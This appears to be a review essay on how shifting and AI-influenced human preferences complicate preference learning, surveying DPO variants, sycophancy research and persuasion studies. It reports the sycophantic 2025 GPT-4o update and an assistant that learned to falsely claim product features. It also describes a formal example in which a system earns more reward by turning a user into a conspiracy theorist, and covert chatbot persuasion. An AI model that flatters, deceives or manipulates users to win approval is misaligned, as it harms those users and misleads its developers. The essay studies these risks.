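| γ | Weight on the first 80 months | Estimated share preferring blunt | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 62% | 1.4 points |
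| 0.95 | 35% | 44% | 2.3 points |
| 0.8 | 1% | 30% | 4.8 points |
| 0.5 | Almost none | 30% | 8.4 points |

Without forgetting, the model still favours blunt comments. At 0.95 it favours the right reply but underestimates the size of the majority that prefers it. At 0.8 it has caught up with the raters' current preferences, but its random error is more than three times as large as with no forgetting. Lowering the value to 0.5 only adds noise. If raters had never changed their minds, any value below 1 would only add noise.

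Son and colleagues divide the error in the same way, into a part from having too little data and a part from using old data. For their theoretical guarantee, they set γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is an upper limit on the total drift and d is the number of features the model uses. This makes the model forget faster when B is larger, but the developer has to know B in advance. In practice, a developer could hold out the newest comparisons and choose the γ whose model predicts them best.

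The experiments used simulated drift and a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, survey answers moved gradually over 100 steps from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted the newest preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In others, the labels came first from one automatic scorer and then from another. The gap between the two methods reached 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When nothing drifted, the two methods did equally well. Adding the time step to each prompt barely helped ordinary DPO, perhaps because the test data came from a later step than any of the training data.

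Because the researchers created the drift themselves, these results can't show how quickly real preferences go out of date. Weighting answers by age also works only for lasting changes. If people want blunt comments every spring, when they apply for jobs, and gentle ones in summer, answers from last spring are a better guide to this spring than the more recent ones from summer. And unless the developer keeps retraining the model, it starts to go out of date again as soon as people begin using it.

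### Approval before and after the outcome is known

Even recent ratings can mislead if people later regret what they approved. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

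The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Before the launch, the new model did well on standard tests and a small group of users liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI first said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

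That explanation is plausible, but the episode is weak evidence for it. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its account includes no ratings from the same users at different times. The people who complained may not have been the ones who clicked thumbs-up.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence from a controlled experiment with two versions of a shopping assistant. The customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant which products have it. One version learned from feedback on the conversation alone, and the other from feedback that also took into account how the purchase turned out. A language model played the customer and supplied the feedback for both. The researchers then had 200 people use the assistants and rate them from 1 to 5, before and after learning whether their purchase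 met the requirement.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

(Buyers showed regret by choosing to return the product.)

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome. The first had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and collecting more ratings at the checkout would not have exposed this. Hindsight helps because the assistant can influence what customers expect, but not what the television can do. A developer who simulates the outcome has to keep the assistant's sales talk out of the simulation to preserve this advantage.

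Shopping is a favourable case because the customer wanted 8K resolution all along. Only the customer's knowledge changed, so the later rating is clearly better informed. Advice about a career or a marriage may take years to prove good or bad, so a simulated outcome would be much closer to a guess.

### Ratings from the same users over several weeks

Ratings can change over time even when no new facts emerge. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal.

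After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, about equally because people had tired of the warm versions and because they had come to like the cold ones more. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the versions throughout the month. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have compared the versions' helpfulness accurately but overestimated how much more engaging people would find the warm ones over time.

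Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. People became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness rose more steeply with the warm versions, though most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to users' psychological or social health. A developer who treats people's wish to continue as a sign of satisfaction could mistake attachment for satisfaction.

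The appeal of an agreeable AI seems to last longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, while others used no AI. People consistently rated the agreeable AI as more helpful and understanding, and their sense that it understood them grew.

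Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend, with people feeling less understood each week. The results might differ because many participants in the Kirk study discussed government policy, or because warmth and agreement are different things. Neither study was designed to explain the difference.

People who used the agreeable AI also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social contact than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Waiting three weeks to ask for ratings would therefore not have led a developer to avoid flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues found the possible harm only by asking about people's lives outside their conversations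 with the AI.

Two other studies suggest that using an AI changes how people want to use it. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked for advice every day for five days. It reports that personalised models changed their attitudes and behaviour when seeking advice and sharing information. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose that support. But in one of its experiments, people stated their preference immediately after a short conversation, so the shift may not have lasted.

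### When changing the person earns more reward

Later ratings are a better guide only if the later self is a better judge, and a system that can change its users can also change the judge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem formally. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a system in state s takes an action a, reaches a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The function R never changes. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for anything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action now affects both the world and the person, with probability

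P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and the reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′). The same event can therefore be good according to one θ and bad according to another.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and gives the first one a value of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, and each step counts according to how Bob feels at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

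−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third onward. Over ten steps, it earns 800 by converting Bob and nothing by respecting his wishes.

A developer who assumes that Bob's preferences are fixed sees one terrible rating followed by nine excellent ones and concludes that he likes conspiracy theories. Training on the total reward then teaches the system to convert people like him. The same ten steps are worth −1,000 by Bob's original preferences and +1,000 by his later ones, because the converted Bob also approves of the step that converted him.

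Making the system plan less far ahead would help here, since converting Bob isn't worthwhile within two steps. But shorter planning can make other cases worse. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further may learn to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise:

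| Definition | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays if the system plans far enough ahead |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early preferences, or pursue an ambition that makes the person miserable |
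| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | It can still permit unwanted influence, and it gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | It rules out beneficial influence and may allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | It permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
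| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | The system must do at least as well as inaction by all of them, so often only inaction qualifies |

The example in the third row is Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that kept acting on his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

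Existing methods correspond roughly to rows of this table. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first row. Standard RLHF for language models is closest to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed them. Methods that target informed preferences belong under privileged reward. Son and colleagues place non-stationary DPO partly under privileged reward, because it treats present preferences as the right ones, and partly under initial reward, because future users will get a model fitted to past preferences.

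The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each definition can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they change, which makes the result more worrying, since real developers know much less. We can't tell from the rewards alone whether influence is bad. A child who hates piano practice and later loves it could have exactly the same rewards as Bob, yet many people would approve of the teacher's influence.

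### Judging how preferences develop

If no single moment provides the right judge, a developer could judge the whole course of change instead. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system should try to improve people's lives within five limits on how it affects their preferences:

- It should not deepen conflicts between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values.
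- At the end, the person should not wish that an available alternative had happened instead.
- It should change preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
- It should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

To measure influence, they compare the preferences expected with the system to those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The gaps at each step must add up to no more than a budget B:

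Σₜ distance(θₜ with the system, θₜ under the baseline) ≤ B

Suppose Bob's interest in conspiracy theories would stay at 0 without the system but jumps to 1 with it. The gap of 1 at each step adds up to 10 over ten steps, so a limit of 3 on the total would rule out this change. Kanwal and Tran describe a second limit as a limit on speed, but their formula caps the size of the gap at each step.

Someone still has to decide which changes are good. A budget of 3 would also prevent the piano teacher from turning reluctance into love. The developer can avoid this by comparing the AI with a human tutor instead of with no tuition, but choosing that baseline already means approving of what tutors do. Asking people at the end doesn't settle which changes are good either, because the converted Bob is content. The rule about factual beliefs would protect him, because conspiracy theories involve claims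 about facts, but it wouldn't protect someone whose taste in music or wish for company had changed.

Kanwal and Tran concede most of this. They say their five limits are one possible set, and that a baseline of no intervention is wrong when someone's present course involves addiction or violence. They leave open how to measure the distances and how large the budgets should be, and they report no experiments. The proposal is therefore more useful as a list of decisions developers already make implicitly than as a method they could apply now. It does make one practical suggestion, that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a unit converter needs less scrutiny than a companion that people talk to every night.

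### How much AI changes people's minds

How strict the requirements should be depends on how much influence AI systems have, which is considerable in direct persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political conversation. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised over three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

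The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them, which rarely happens in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more natural setting with 3,160 American voters. Everyone used a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight, one group's chatbot argued against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation openly meant to change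 their minds.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The 1-point estimate is consistent with no effect, though the broader measure of attitudes showed a small shift. One reason for the gap is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the message, even after the researchers added features to the chatbot to bring up economic topics. Low exposure explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the message was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

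The comparison probably overstates the difference between the two methods' lasting effects, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. In a related test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations at first to 0.101 three weeks later.

The covert instructions were also deliberately mild, and the researchers didn't train the model to persuade. Yet people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased, and less willing to keep using it. Preference learning may discourage heavy-handed persuasion for a similar reason. When Velez and colleagues had a reward model score replies to the same messages, it scored the covert replies higher than the openly persuasive ones. This effect would offer less protection against covert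 influence, and none against flattery, which users often like.

The small covert effect is reassuring about a chatbot that occasionally slips in a political argument. It is weaker evidence about preferences such as how much agreement people expect or whether they take a problem to a friend, because an agreeable chatbot can affect these in every conversation, whatever the topic.

The same design could also measure those preferences. Users of the unmodified chatbot would supply the baseline that Kanwal and Tran's budget requires, and the difference between the groups would be the system's influence. But it took thousands of people and eight weeks to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in attitudes to one policy, and the researchers knew in advance which attitude to measure. A developer looking for unintended changes would have to guess which preferences the system might alter and ask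 about them before people start using it.
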